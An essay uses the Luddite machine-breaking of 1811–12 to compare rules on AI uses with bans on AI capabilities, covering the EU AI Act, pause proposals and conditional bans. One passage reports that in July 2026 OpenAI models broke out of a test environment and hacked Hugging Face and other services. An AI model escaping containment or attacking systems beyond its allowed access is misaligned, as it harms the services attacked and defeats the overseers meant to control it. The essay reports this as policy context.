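# Regulating AI uses or banning AI capabilities: what the history of machine-breaking shows

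## What is the difference between a rule on use and a ban on a capability?

People who object to a new technology can ask for rules on how others use it, or they can try to stop the technology itself. British textile workers did both in 1811–12, when the Luddites broke knitting and cloth-finishing machines across the Midlands and the north of England. British workers destroyed machinery in disputes from the seventeenth century until about 1830. Campaigners on artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice. Some want laws against particular uses, such as mass surveillance, and others want developers to stop training more powerful systems.

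A use rule allows a technology but sets conditions on how, where or by whom it is used. A capability ban prohibits building or possessing a technology, or an AI system able to do certain things, whatever the intended use. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) prints two threatening letters from the spring of 1812, both in Ludd's name, that show the difference. In one, the writer ordered George Rowbottom, a hosier near Nottingham who gave out knitting to village workers, to give out nothing unless it was "full fashion full price", and drew a gallows beside the threat. Rowbottom could keep the knitting frames on that condition. In the other, the writer offered a Yorkshire cloth finisher named Smith no terms for keeping his shearing frames, machines that trimmed the surface of woollen cloth. Smith was to pull them down, or 300 men would come to destroy them.

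The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society have run since September 2025, makes the same distinction between limits on AI uses (what people may do with a system) and limits on AI behaviours (what the system can do). Its examples include a ban on social scoring, which limits use, and a ban on developing systems that can copy themselves without human permission, which limits behaviour.

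### Control points from research to use

Every restriction applies at one or more of five control points between an idea and its everyday use: research, building, sale, deployment and use.

Restrictions on research aim to stop people finding out how to make something. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would outlaw research leading towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The textile trades offer only a rough parallel. In 1795 Samuel Cook faced prosecution for putting up an "experimental" gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth, on the edge of Marlborough in Wiltshire. The prosecution failed (Griffin, *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*).

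The gig mill is also an example of a restriction at the building stage, because a law from the reign of Edward VI, in the mid-sixteenth century, prohibited the machine (Binfield, 2004, *Writings of the Luddites*). On paper, this was the closest the textile trades came to a capability ban, but clothiers kept installing gig mills. With AI, a developer can restrict what a model is able to do while building it. For example, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2 (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*).

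A restriction on sale or hire would have limited who could buy knitting frames or rent them out. In the years after 1802, many people bought frames to rent out, some of them with no connection to the hosiery trade, and knitters accused these newcomers of being among the first to cut wages. The European Union's AI Act applies at the stage of sale or hire because it regulates "placing on the market". According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission reads that phrase to cover any commercial supply within the Union, including online access through an API, which lets one program use another.

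Deployment means putting a finished technology to work. When two clothiers in Warminster, Wiltshire, introduced gig mills in April 1802, their workers walked out. OpenAI held back one of its own models at the same stage in August 2026 because the model was skilled at hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The last control point is use, where rules limit what a running machine may do. Charles II's charter for the Framework Knitters' Company allowed knitters to make only "full-wrought" stockings, shaped on the frame itself. The United States and China have agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

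The stage at which a restriction applies does not determine whether it is a use rule or a capability ban. *Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits placing certain systems on the market, putting them into service or using them for manipulative, exploitative or surveillance practices. The online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* lists eight such practices from February 2025 and two more from December 2026. Although the law calls these restrictions prohibitions and applies them at three stages, they are still use rules, because a developer may build a model of any power as long as nobody uses it for those practices.

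Anderljung and Hazell argue against always intervening before anyone can do harm, because restricting what a technology can do may burden honest users more than the people it targets. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They favour restricting capabilities only where other measures fall short, the possible harm is high and a targeted method exists. They define such restrictions broadly, counting checks on a customer's identity as well as refusals to build a model. Sometimes it is better to restrict something other than the technology. For example, export controls linked to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict the ingredients of poisons, not information about toxicity.

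### Hobsbawm's two kinds of machine-breaking

In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) argued that many historians had confused machine-breaking as a way of bargaining with employers with machine-breaking out of hostility to the machine. Until then, they had treated it as a blind and pointless reaction to progress.

Workers who broke machines to bargain wanted better pay or conditions and did not particularly object to the machines. They attacked property because that was where an employer was vulnerable. Hobsbawm named this "collective bargaining by riot". Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery during the riots of the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. Miners near Newcastle smashed pumping engines in 1789, though the engines had taken nobody's job and, as Griffin points out, deep mining depended on them. Workers also attacked property other than machines. Weavers at Melksham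 in 1738 cut the threads in one clothier's looms because he had lowered his prices, and in 1802 Wiltshire shearmen burned the hayricks of clothiers they disliked.

Hobsbawm explains machine-breaking as a practical tactic. A strike works only if everybody stops, and weavers and knitters were scattered across villages, badly paid and without strike funds, so an employer could usually find someone to carry on working. Breaking the machines prevented this. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham wrote that most hosiers owned the frames and rented them to the knitters, and that breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce the hosiers.

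Workers were hostile to machines themselves when the machines threatened to replace skilled people. In 1675 silk weavers in Spitalfields, London, rioted against looms on which one man could do the work of nearly twenty. Hobsbawm thought this kind of machine-breaking was rarer and more selective than its reputation suggests. The spinning-jenny, for example, spun many threads at once. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80 destroyed large jennies, which suited only factories, but spared any with 24 spindles or fewer. After 1815 printers accepted the new power-presses, which did not much damage their position, with little trouble.

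Griffin questions part of this account, arguing that riot was not always a substitute for organisation. Hobsbawm placed bargaining by riot in trades where organised unions hardly existed, but the Wiltshire cloth workers of 1802 had a short-lived union of sorts, the Brief Institution, and used strikes, threats and arson together.

Bargaining by riot and hostility to the machine correspond only approximately to use rules and capability bans, because what people break is poor evidence of what they want. The Newcastle miners, for example, stopped the pumps completely because they wanted better terms.

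### The stocking frame

The distinction is even harder to draw for the knitting frames of Nottinghamshire. The stocking frame was about two centuries old by 1811. On an ordinary frame, the knitter shaped the stocking while making it. Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* explains that a wide frame had more needles in a row and produced a broader piece of flat fabric, from which workers cut out and sewed stockings. These stockings, called "cut-ups", took less time and skill to make, and hosiers paid less for them.

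Knitters had long worked wide frames "without dispute", in Randall's words, to make pantaloons. They objected when hosiers used the frames to make stockings. These stockings, known as cut-ups, were poor goods that sellers passed off as the better kind, which threatened the trade's reputation as well as its wages. Knitters also believed that cut-ups broke the terms of Charles II's charter. Local observers disagreed over whether the rioters objected to the machine or to how it was used. In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* reported that they were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the frames made worthless and deceptive goods. A month earlier the *Nottingham Journal* had described the targets as frames of a new construction, and the Duke of Newcastle had written to the government about "a new machine" that let manufacturers hire women in place of men.

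The pattern of damage mostly supports the *Review*. At Bulwell, on the night of 10 November 1811, attackers destroyed every wide frame in a hosier's house and did not touch the standard ones. Later that month rioters also broke some standard frames on which hosiers were paying reduced wages, so they were not choosing frames by width alone.

Still, the knitters opposed one use of the wide frame, and breaking the frame prevented every use, including making pantaloons. The most likely reason they broke frames, though this is an inference, is that no one could check what each of hundreds of rented frames in scattered villages was making. People who cannot police how a machine is used are apt to attack the machine. The charter itself provided for the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles".

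General-purpose AI raises the same difficulty. Anderljung and Hazell note that anyone with a copy of the early image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Once users have their own copies of a model, a rule about what it may produce can be very hard to enforce, and the debate returns to what developers may build or release.

### Pauses, moratoria and bans

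A moratorium is a formal halt to an activity for a set time or until some condition is met. In an AI pause, one developer or every developer stops training more capable AI systems.

The best-known proposal for an AI pause is an open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked for a six-month halt to training any model larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that other AI research could continue and that existing systems could stay on the market. The institute hoped that the companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. The halt was a means to better terms, so the letter, though peaceful, is closer to bargaining by riot than to hostility towards the machine.

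OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its AI training in the summer of 2026. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended. It continued smaller training runs throughout.

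A timed halt ends automatically on a set date. A conditional halt, like the one on OpenAI's largest run, continues until somebody shows that the condition is met. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to resume, and the outcome depends heavily on who judges the evidence. A permanent ban has no provision for ending it, so lifting it takes a new law or treaty.

The most prominent calls to ban an AI capability are conditional. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) contains the full text. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used the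 word "moratorium", but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. By the definitions above, it is a moratorium on a capability, with two conditions, and it does not name anyone to judge whether they have been met.

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, but people could go on using today's AI. The halt would last until researchers had dealt with the catastrophic risks, which could take decades. A company subject to the treaty would find it hard to tell such a long halt from a ban. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but argue that superintelligence is an exception.

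### Four measures of success

Whether a campaign worked depends on whether one measures delay, better terms or lasting law. Delay is the extra time before a technology spreads. Better terms are gains in pay, conditions or protection for the people the technology affects. Lasting law is a rule that outlives the campaign. The woollen workers did badly on this last measure, because in 1809 Parliament repealed the old statute against hiring workers who had not served an apprenticeship.

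The last measure is whether a campaign avoids backfiring. A campaign backfires when it leaves its supporters further from their aim than if they had never begun. This can happen through repression, as when Parliament answered the Luddites by making frame-breaking punishable by death. It can also happen through displacement, when a restricted activity moves to another firm, region or country. After a gang broke 54 lace machines at Heathcoat and Boden's factory in Loughborough, Heathcoat moved production to Devon, according to the University of Nottingham.

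All four measures require estimating the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. This is often impossible. In Rossendale, Lancashire, for example, wool merchants and manufacturers passed resolutions against power-looms some years before workers smashed any, so if looms spread slowly there, reluctant employers might have been as much of a cause as rioters.

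The measures can also give opposite results. In 1830 farm labourers across much of rural England broke threshing machines and demanded higher wages. Hobsbawm found that the labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won, but that the threshing machines did not come back on anything like the old scale.

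## What did the Luddites demand, and what did they win?

The Luddites came from three trades that wanted different things. Framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking frames in March 1811. Croppers, who finished woollen cloth in the West Riding of Yorkshire, joined in February 1812, and cotton weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire followed within weeks.

All three groups faced the same government and the same slump. Randall traces the slump to the Orders in Council, decrees from 1807 onwards by which Britain blockaded ports under Napoleon's control. The United States retaliated in 1809 by closing its ports to British ships, which hurt cotton and wool in particular. A speculative boom then collapsed, and poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 drove up the price of food. These shared conditions allow a rough comparison between one region's campaign over how employers used a machine and the other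 two regions' campaigns to get rid of a machine.

### Nottinghamshire: prices, cut-ups and untrained labour

The knitters' first action did no lasting damage. In February and early March 1811 they went into workshops at Arnold, a village north of Nottingham, and took the jack-wires out of the stocking frames, which could not work without them. According to Griffin, they left the wires in local churches as "hostages". The hosiers could have the wires back if they paid fair prices, employed men who had served an apprenticeship, stopped making cut-ups on wide frames and paid wages in money instead of goods.

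Two of these four demands were use rules in the strict sense, because they concerned what a frame made and who worked it. They were closely linked, because hosiers could give the simpler work on cut-ups to women or "colts", workers who had not served an apprenticeship, for less money. The other two demands were about pay. John Smith, one of Nottingham's members of parliament, explained the complaint about payment in goods in a Commons debate. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary proceedings, he said that masters overcharged for the shoes, cloth or food they handed out, so that a wage of twenty shillings a week might really be worth fifteen. Hansard also records his later remark that only the lesser masters did this.

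The hosiers who made cut-ups would not compromise. On 11 March knitters from the villages gathered in Nottingham to put their case, and left quietly when the magistrates called out troops. Later that day a large crowd at Arnold broke fifty frames by Randall's account, or sixty in the reports Griffin used. More attacks followed. At a public meeting on 26 March, the hosiers condemned the frame-breaking but recommended that the whole trade go back to "the OLD PRICES" for full-fashioned work, meaning stockings shaped on the frame.

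Apart from a few attacks in the next three weeks, the knitters then stopped breaking frames until the autumn. Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, mainly credits the hosiers who came to terms. Two London magistrates the government sent to Nottingham gave another reason, that short summer nights offered less cover.

The knitters had won a price rise in about two weeks, but the hosiers' resolution covered only full-fashioned work and contained no promise about cut-ups or apprenticeship. Over the following months trade worsened and hosiers used more wide frames. In November the knitters began breaking frames again, on a larger scale. At Sutton-in-Ashfield they broke many frames belonging to a hosier who made cheap goods at reduced prices and paid for much of the work in goods. Some Nottingham hosiers tried to bring their frames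 in from the villages for safety, which left the knitters who rented them without work. A crowd stopped one of the carts and smashed its load at the roadside.

At a meeting in November the hosiers gave way on price again, moving the March rates closer to what the knitters wanted, and some makers of plain silk stockings added sixpence a pair for black silk. The knitters published an address of thanks that named the firms which had signed. Randall takes the list as a promise that nobody would touch those firms' frames. On 4 December the hosiers offered to consider the knitters' other grievances if the disorder ended, and two days later the *Nottingham Review* printed the prices the two sides had settled on in 1805. Attacks fell off for a while but resumed once it was clear that many hosiers would ignore the agreement. By the end of January the *Nottingham Journal* was reporting nearly a hundred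 broken frames in a week.

### Why the price agreements collapsed

Each agreement was voluntary, so it bound only the hosiers who chose to keep it. A hosier who paid less than the agreed rates could undercut those who honoured them, and with orders falling, the others had to cut wages too or lose business. Thomas Becher, a local sympathiser who wrote to the Home Secretary in February 1812, blamed the renewed trouble on hosiers who had not paid the rates agreed the previous spring.

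The trade's structure made underpayment easy. Nottingham merchants often dealt with village knitters through middlemen, or "bag hosiers", who could keep part of what the merchant paid for the knitters' work. Roberts cites an 1833 estimate that middlemen handled half of all shaped stockings and two-thirds of cut-ups. The estimate was made some twenty years after the Luddites, but it suggests that a resolution passed in Nottingham could do little to control what a knitter in Basford or Bulwell was paid.

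Besides the country hosiers who underpaid, Randall blames powerful hosiers in Nottingham itself, who resisted any compromise. The town corporation set up a secret committee with the leading hosiers and gave it about £2,000 to reward informers. The knitters' leaders could not control their own side. Roberts found that some bands went on breaking frames while others were negotiating, and that they did not always limit their attacks to wide frames and frames used for underpaid work. Hosiers who had made concessions therefore could not be sure that the attacks would stop.

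Events in Derbyshire suggest that a quick, general concession could work better. The Derby hosiers came to terms just over a week after frame-breaking began in their county, and Roberts thinks this largely confined the trouble to villages near the Nottinghamshire border.

The knitters won their price rises by destroying a small share of the machines. The historian Jeff Horn, in Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, estimates that by February 1812 they had broken about 1,000 of the 25,000 frames in the Midlands, or 4 per cent, in at least a hundred attacks. He values the broken frames at between £6,000 and £10,000. The hosiers were presumably more worried about losing the other 24,000 frames than about the damage already done.

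The Midlands Luddites made limited demands, but their methods were not gentle. Roberts counted 151 incidents in the two main phases of Midlands Luddism, all but 27 of them in Nottinghamshire. Between October 1811 and February 1812 he found 17 cases of arson and only 14 threatening letters. He argues that historians have called the Midlands Luddites moderate by mistaking modest aims for modest tactics.

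### Yorkshire: the shearing frame

Croppers trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears, and they expected the shearing frame to destroy their trade. Their long fight over the gig mill had already ended in defeat in 1809, when Parliament repealed the old laws on the woollen industry.

William Horsfall installed shearing frames in his mill at Marsden, near Huddersfield, in 1807. William Cartwright and others followed from 1809. Adoption was slow at first, in part because owners feared retaliation. When trade collapsed, smaller master dressers, who ran finishing shops and still cut cloth by hand, could not match the large mills' costs, so some reluctantly bought frames too.

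The attacks began on 22 February 1812, when about a hundred men with blackened faces smashed the frames in two sets of workshops near Huddersfield. Their leader then called the roll by number instead of by name, and they marched away. *Huddersfield magistrate Joseph Radcliffe writes to the Home Office about new attacks* (Luddite Bicentenary, 2012) reproduces a letter that Radcliffe wrote a week later. He wrote that the rioters "assemble in the night, suddenly break the machines & depart", and he asked for another hundred infantry because he had to station men in all the neighbouring villages.

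Some of these attacks were precise. At Honley a master dresser named James Brook had already taken his one shearing frame apart, hoping to be left alone. The Luddites smashed the pieces but did not touch his other shears. By early April most of the small masters who had bought frames had dismantled them or seen them broken. In six weeks the croppers had nearly cleared the machine out of the small workshops.

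That left the large mills. On 9 April about 300 men broke into Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury, near Wakefield, and did damage that contemporaries put at £700. A few nights later a large party attacked Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Cartwright had kept soldiers in the building every night and had built a barrier of flagstones at the windows for the defenders to shoot from behind. Under heavy fire, the attackers went at the doors with sledgehammers and then axes, and gave up just as the soldiers were fixing bayonets. They left behind two badly wounded men, John Booth and Samuel Hartley, neither of them a cropper, and both died.

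The defeat at Rawfolds mattered beyond that mill. Randall explains that as long as Rawfolds and mills like it finished cloth by machine, they undercut every small master who had given the machines up. A small master could reinstall the frames and expect a Luddite attack, or keep working by hand and lose the business. In Nottinghamshire, the hosiers who underpaid their workers had put the same kind of pressure on their competitors. In both places, the campaigners restrained only the employers they could reach, and the rest profited from that restraint.

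After Rawfolds some of the croppers turned to murder. On 18 April gunmen shot at Cartwright on the road from Huddersfield and missed. Later that month four men killed Horsfall as he rode home from Huddersfield market. He had mounted cannon at his mill, and people said he had boasted that he would ride up to his saddle girths in Luddite blood. From then on bands in the West Riding mostly raided houses for weapons.

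The croppers never got an agreement from anyone, but Randall notes that after the attacks the master dressers did not try to put their shearing frames back, so fear kept the frames out for a time.

### Lancashire and Cheshire: the power loom

Most cotton weavers worked at home on hand looms. Edmund Cartwright invented a powered loom in about 1787, but early versions did not succeed, and a Manchester factory that tried them in 1791 burned down in suspicious circumstances. By 1811 better versions could weave coarse calico at a profit, and larger manufacturers were putting them into factories. The weavers could see that these factory looms threatened to end weaving at home.

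Weavers first tried to get manufacturers to agree to limits on using steam looms, but failed. By March 1812, an informer was reporting that the weavers were determined "to do away with those steam looms".

The attacks were larger and more open than those in Yorkshire. On 14 April a crowd in Stockport broke the windows of several weaving factories in daylight. More than 3,000 people then forced their way into Goodair's steam-powered factory at nearby Edgley, destroyed the looms and cut up the cloth on them. Some of the same people had seized food in Macclesfield the day before.

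On 20 April a crowd with guns attacked Daniel Burton's mill at Middleton, north of Manchester. The defenders fired back and fatally wounded five attackers. The next day the crowd returned with armed miners and still could not get in, so they destroyed Burton's house instead. Some days later the firm announced that it had "determined not to work their looms any more". People said its insurers would not cover the losses.

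Four days after the first attack on Burton's, rioters burned down Wray and Duncuft's mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton, with about 170 steam looms inside. Soldiers had come from Bolton that morning, found nobody there and gone back. The loss was over £6,000, as much as Horn's lower estimate for all the frames broken in the Midlands.

None of this won a general concession on power looms. Burton's decision came closest, but it followed two attacks in which the crowd failed to get into the mill, and the firm seems to have been concerned about insurance. It is also hard to see what the other owners could have offered. The crowds that April were angry about bread and politics as well as looms, and the dead at Middleton included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. This suggests that a manufacturer who gave up power looms could not have counted on being left in peace, although the weavers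 did have committees that could have negotiated.

### The Frame Breaking Act and the army

An Act of 1788 already allowed courts to transport frame-breakers to a penal colony for up to fourteen years. On 14 February 1812 the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, asked the Commons to make the offence punishable by death. He told members that the rioters had broken nearly 1,000 frames and that the riots arose only from disputes between masters and workmen. He traced the trouble to the collapse of a boom in trade with South America, which had left many workers without jobs.

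The bill passed its second reading three days later by 94 votes to 17. Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* records opponents arguing that nobody could call the old penalty too weak when the government had not prosecuted anyone under it. The authorities lacked witnesses, and a neighbour who would not help to transport a man was even less likely to help hang him. George Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk, opposed the Luddites but shared this worry, because his informers had told him they would stop helping if their evidence could lead to an execution. Sir Samuel Romilly, who campaigned against capital punishment, pointed out that an apprentice could die under the bill for breaking a tool in a quarrel with his master. At the third reading, according to Hansard, one supporter recommended the bill "not in the certainty, but in the hope" that it would end the disturbances.

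The bill became law on 20 March 1812 as the Frame Breaking Act. It covered only the hosiery and lace trades, not shearing frames or power looms, and was due to expire on 1 March 1814. It also required anyone who had someone else's frame in their house to tell the owner of any damage within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48. That clause was plainly meant for knitters who rented their frames and kept quiet about who had broken them.

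The Act probably did not end frame-breaking in Nottinghamshire. When Ryder introduced the bill, he said that the disturbances had "altogether subsided" for more than a week, though Randall found that some attacks continued into March. Randall thinks the threat of hanging and the arrival of more troops changed the mood in the county, but that the Act was as useless for prosecutions as the 1788 law before it. But the 1788 law had just begun to work. In March the Nottinghamshire assizes sentenced five men to transportation under it, because they had committed their offences before the new Act existed.

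The military response was very large, though historians' figures differ, mostly because some count the militia and others don't. Ryder said that the government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham between 14 November and 9 December 1811, more than it had ever used against a local disturbance. For the whole campaign, Horn gives 12,000 troops. Randall counts roughly the same total, with about 7,000 under General Maitland around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. He adds local militia, perhaps 12,000 in Yorkshire and a similar number in Lancashire and Cheshire, and cites another historian's estimate of 35,000 in all.

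Besides guarding the mills, Maitland sent spies into Luddite groups and patrols into the hills at night. Magistrates arrested many suspects and probably tortured some of them. Historians generally date the end of the Luddite threat to the special assizes and mass hangings of January 1813. But knitters in the Midlands kept breaking frames in short bursts until early 1817, destroying a few hundred more. Machine-breaking lasted longest in their trade, the only one the capital statute covered.

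The campaigns clearly backfired on the people who were hanged or transported. Horn goes further and argues that machine-breaking in England, unlike in France, sped up the changes it opposed. But he gives no figures for how quickly employers adopted machines, and the Yorkshire masters who left their shearing frames in pieces are evidence against him, at least for 1812.

### Were concessions what the Luddites wanted?

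Concessions from employers are a fair measure of the Luddites' success only if concessions were their aim. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), thought they wanted more. He called Luddism a "quasi-insurrectionary movement" that was always close to revolution, and he linked it to Parliament's decision to abandon the old laws that protected workers. In his preface he objected to judging people only by whether later events proved them right. Malcolm Thomis, writing in 1970, saw little connection between Luddism and radical politics. He described the Luddites as people who broke machines as a deliberate and calculated policy, and he distinguished them from the food rioters and parliamentary reformers of the same years.

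John Dinwiddy's later study partly supports each of them. He found that industrial and political protest became entangled in the north in the later stages of Luddism, but he found no sign of this in the East Midlands. The government's own evidence fits that view. In July 1812 a secret committee of the Commons reported on Lancashire, Yorkshire and Cheshire (Hansard prints the report under the heading *Nightly Watch Regulation Bill*). It found that the rioters had set out to destroy machinery and had soon begun to seize arms as well, but it could not say what their ultimate object was. It is therefore reasonable to judge the Luddites up to about the end of April 1812 by what they got from employers. What they were asking for after that is much less clear.

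### How much did the kind of demand matter?

The table sets out the results in the three regions up to the summer of 1812.

| Region | Main demands | Main targets | What employers conceded | What changed without a concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire | Better prices, no cut-ups, no untrained labour | Rented frames in village houses and workshops | Price rises in March and November 1811, which many hosiers ignored | Little |
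| Yorkshire | Removal of shearing frames | Small finishing shops, then large mills | Nothing | Most small masters stopped using the frames |
| Lancashire and Cheshire | Removal of power looms | Weaving factories | Nothing general | One mill burned down and another stopped its looms |

At first sight, the results depended on what each group demanded. The knitters asked for things that hosiers could grant and still stay in business, and they got some of them. The croppers and weavers wanted owners to scrap expensive new machines, and the owners refused.

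But the knitters won only on price. Their other demands, which would have regulated how hosiers used the frames, failed, and the hosiers who made cut-ups kept making them. Nottinghamshire is therefore good evidence that workers could extract money by attacking machines, but poor evidence that they could change how employers used them. A price rise was also easy to reverse, since a hosier could agree to sixpence a pair during the attacks and stop paying it once they ended.

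The machines also made a difference. A stocking frame was useless without a knitter, so even an unsympathetic hosier would need the knitters again the next week. The shearing frame and the power loom replaced much of the skilled labour, and the big Yorkshire mill owners believed that the croppers would soon be redundant. A threat to stop work has little force against an employer who is trying to do without the workers. In all three regions the workers' demand matched the machine's effect on their bargaining position, and three cases are too few to separate the effect of the demand from that of the bargaining position.

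Some of the variation in the Luddites' success has nothing to do with their demands. The Yorkshire croppers wanted the same thing everywhere, but they succeeded in the small shops and failed at Rawfolds. In Nottinghamshire, only 16 of the 123 episodes that Roberts mapped took place in Nottingham, though the town had about a quarter of the county's frames. He points out that village knitters often worked on the ground floor, near woods and fields, while town workshops were usually on the top floor of a three-storey building and close to the troops. Guards seem to have mattered more than size, since the Luddites successfully attacked large mills at Horbury and Westhoughton when no soldiers were there. But the owners of those mills conceded nothing afterwards, so how easy a target was to attack explains what the Luddites managed to break better than it explains what employers agreed to.

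The slump hit all three regions, so it cannot explain the differences between them, except perhaps through timing. The Nottinghamshire hosiers made their first concession in March 1811, before the government had taken much notice. The northern workers never had a quiet period in which to bargain. By the time the croppers started breaking machines in February 1812, ministers had been moving troops for three months, and the Commons had just passed the bill to make breaking stocking frames punishable by death.

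The croppers had also asked for rules first. They spent years defending the gig mill laws and lost, and Randall thinks that by 1812 they saw no point in talking to people who would not listen. They demanded the machine's removal partly because of that defeat. The Nottinghamshire knitters still had some faith in the law. In the spring of 1812, with the frame-breaking mostly over, they formed a committee to ask Parliament for an Act binding every hosier, including those who had ignored the agreements.

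## What happened when workers asked Parliament for rules?

Textile workers had been asking Parliament for regulation for most of a century before the knitters formed their committee in 1812, though many people conclude from Luddism that the workers should have tried this instead of breaking machines. They sometimes won, but more often Parliament refused, and in 1809 it abolished existing rules.

### The weavers' agreement of 1727

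In 1726 a slump in the cloth trade coincided with a bad harvest, and in November weavers rioted in west Wiltshire and in nearby Frome, Somerset. Troops fired on the crowd and killed a man. According to the Victoria County History's *Textile industries since 1550* (1959), the government feared a plot to restore the exiled Stuart kings and sent an MP, Giles Earle, to investigate. Earle and the other observers all blamed some of the clothiers, the merchants who employed the weavers, for lengthening the warp (the threads stretched along the loom) without raising the pay per piece. The weavers were therefore making more cloth for the same money.

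More than 1,100 weavers signed a petition. The Privy Council, the king's senior advisers, summoned both sides and told them to reach an agreement, which Parliament immediately made law. Hobsbawm describes the result as "something like a collective contract".

Wiltshire clothiers seem to have paid by the yard from then on, which ended the trick with the warp. But the law did not settle the rate per yard or stop clothiers from paying in goods. When workers rioted over lower pay in 1738, the government hanged three of the ringleaders. The usual rate for weaving the finest broadcloth was still 1s. 3d. a yard at the end of the century, despite a great rise in the cost of living. Payment by the yard probably lasted because any weaver could measure the cloth and see whether the clothier was cheating.

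In 1756 weavers in Gloucestershire demanded that magistrates set wages, and Parliament passed a law to that effect for Gloucestershire, Somerset and Wiltshire. The Gloucestershire magistrates issued a list of rates. The Somerset magistrates decided the task was impossible, and those in Wiltshire ignored the law. Parliament repealed it the following year. The Victoria County History concludes that the trade was too complex for any outside body to regulate, but the law also could not make unwilling magistrates act.

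### The old law against gig mills

The shearmen of the West of England and the croppers of Yorkshire started from a stronger position, because the mid-sixteenth-century law against gig mills was still on the statute book and they only had to get it enforced.

Few people had tried to enforce the old law on gig mills. Clothiers in Wiltshire and Gloucestershire were using the machines on coarse white cloth in the early eighteenth century, and in the 1790s Gloucestershire clothiers began to use them on fine cloth without any trouble from their workers. Wiltshire lost trade as a result, and a few clothiers there set up gig mills. In 1802 the shearmen went to court and also burned property, while the weavers started a separate campaign to revive other forgotten statutes. The croppers, who faced the same machine, also defended the old law. The employers wanted Parliament to repeal all the old statutes.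 Parliament suspended the woollen statutes in 1803, renewed the suspension each year, and held inquiries in 1803 and 1806.

The gig mill law gave little help to the croppers, who were worried about their jobs. The economic historian William Cunningham explains in *The Industrial Revolution* that nobody was sure whether the new gig mills were the same machine that the Tudor Parliament had banned. The law did not cover the shearing frame, a recent invention that threatened the croppers more. The Tudor ban had also rested on the claim that gig mills spoiled the cloth, not on a wish to protect jobs, so the committee of 1806 mainly asked about quality. Once its members were satisfied that the machine did the work as well as a man could, they saw no reason to enforce the ban.

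The same committee heard from the small master clothiers of Yorkshire, who made cloth at home with their families and a few employees. They feared that factories would turn them into wage labourers, and many petitioned Parliament to keep the Elizabethan apprenticeship rules and to enforce a law from the reign of Philip and Mary that limited the number of looms in one building. The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) warmly praised this domestic system because it let a young man of good character set up on credit and spread the losses of a bad year over thousands of small businesses. But the committee thought the clothiers' fears were groundless. The factories around Leeds, Halifax and Huddersfield made at most 8,000 pieces of cloth a year, while home producers had raised their yearly output of broadcloth by about 100,000 pieces since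 1792.

These figures were a fair answer to the clothiers, at least for 1806. But the committee added that even if merchants had been rushing to build factories, that would not have justified a law to stop them, because every Briton had a right to use his capital as he saw fit. Workers could not have answered that objection with any evidence of harm.

Much of Wiltshire sympathised with the workers, including magistrates who were slow to help the clothiers, and some small manufacturers disliked a change that favoured their richer rivals. This support did not sway Parliament. The government minister George Rose introduced a bill that became law on 15 June 1809 and, according to the online article *Woollen Manufacture Act 1810*, repealed almost 40 enactments. By 1814 Parliament had also abolished the general apprenticeship laws and the magistrates' power to set wages. Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking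 in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, counts these repeals among the state's measures of repression, alongside the laws against trade unions.

### A minimum wage for cotton weavers

Cotton was a newer industry with no Tudor statutes to revive, so its weavers wanted a new law to stop their wages falling. The trade was overcrowded, and *The Industrial Revolution* adds that British firms were exporting yarn for German manufacturers to weave, which left little demand on the Continent for British cloth.

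In May 1808 Rose introduced a minimum wage bill, but MPs opposed it so strongly that he withdrew it. Thousands of weavers then gathered in Manchester, where soldiers killed one of them, and a large strike followed. Cunningham quotes a speaker in a parliamentary debate who described the cotton weavers' request as "backed with the consent of their employers". Some employers had reason to consent, since a legal minimum would have bound their competitors too.

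At the start of the nineteenth century a handloom weaver might earn up to 23 shillings a week, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, but by 1826 weavers were working long hours for very little. It is hard to say how much a minimum wage would have helped, since it could have protected the weavers who kept their work but not created more orders for cloth.

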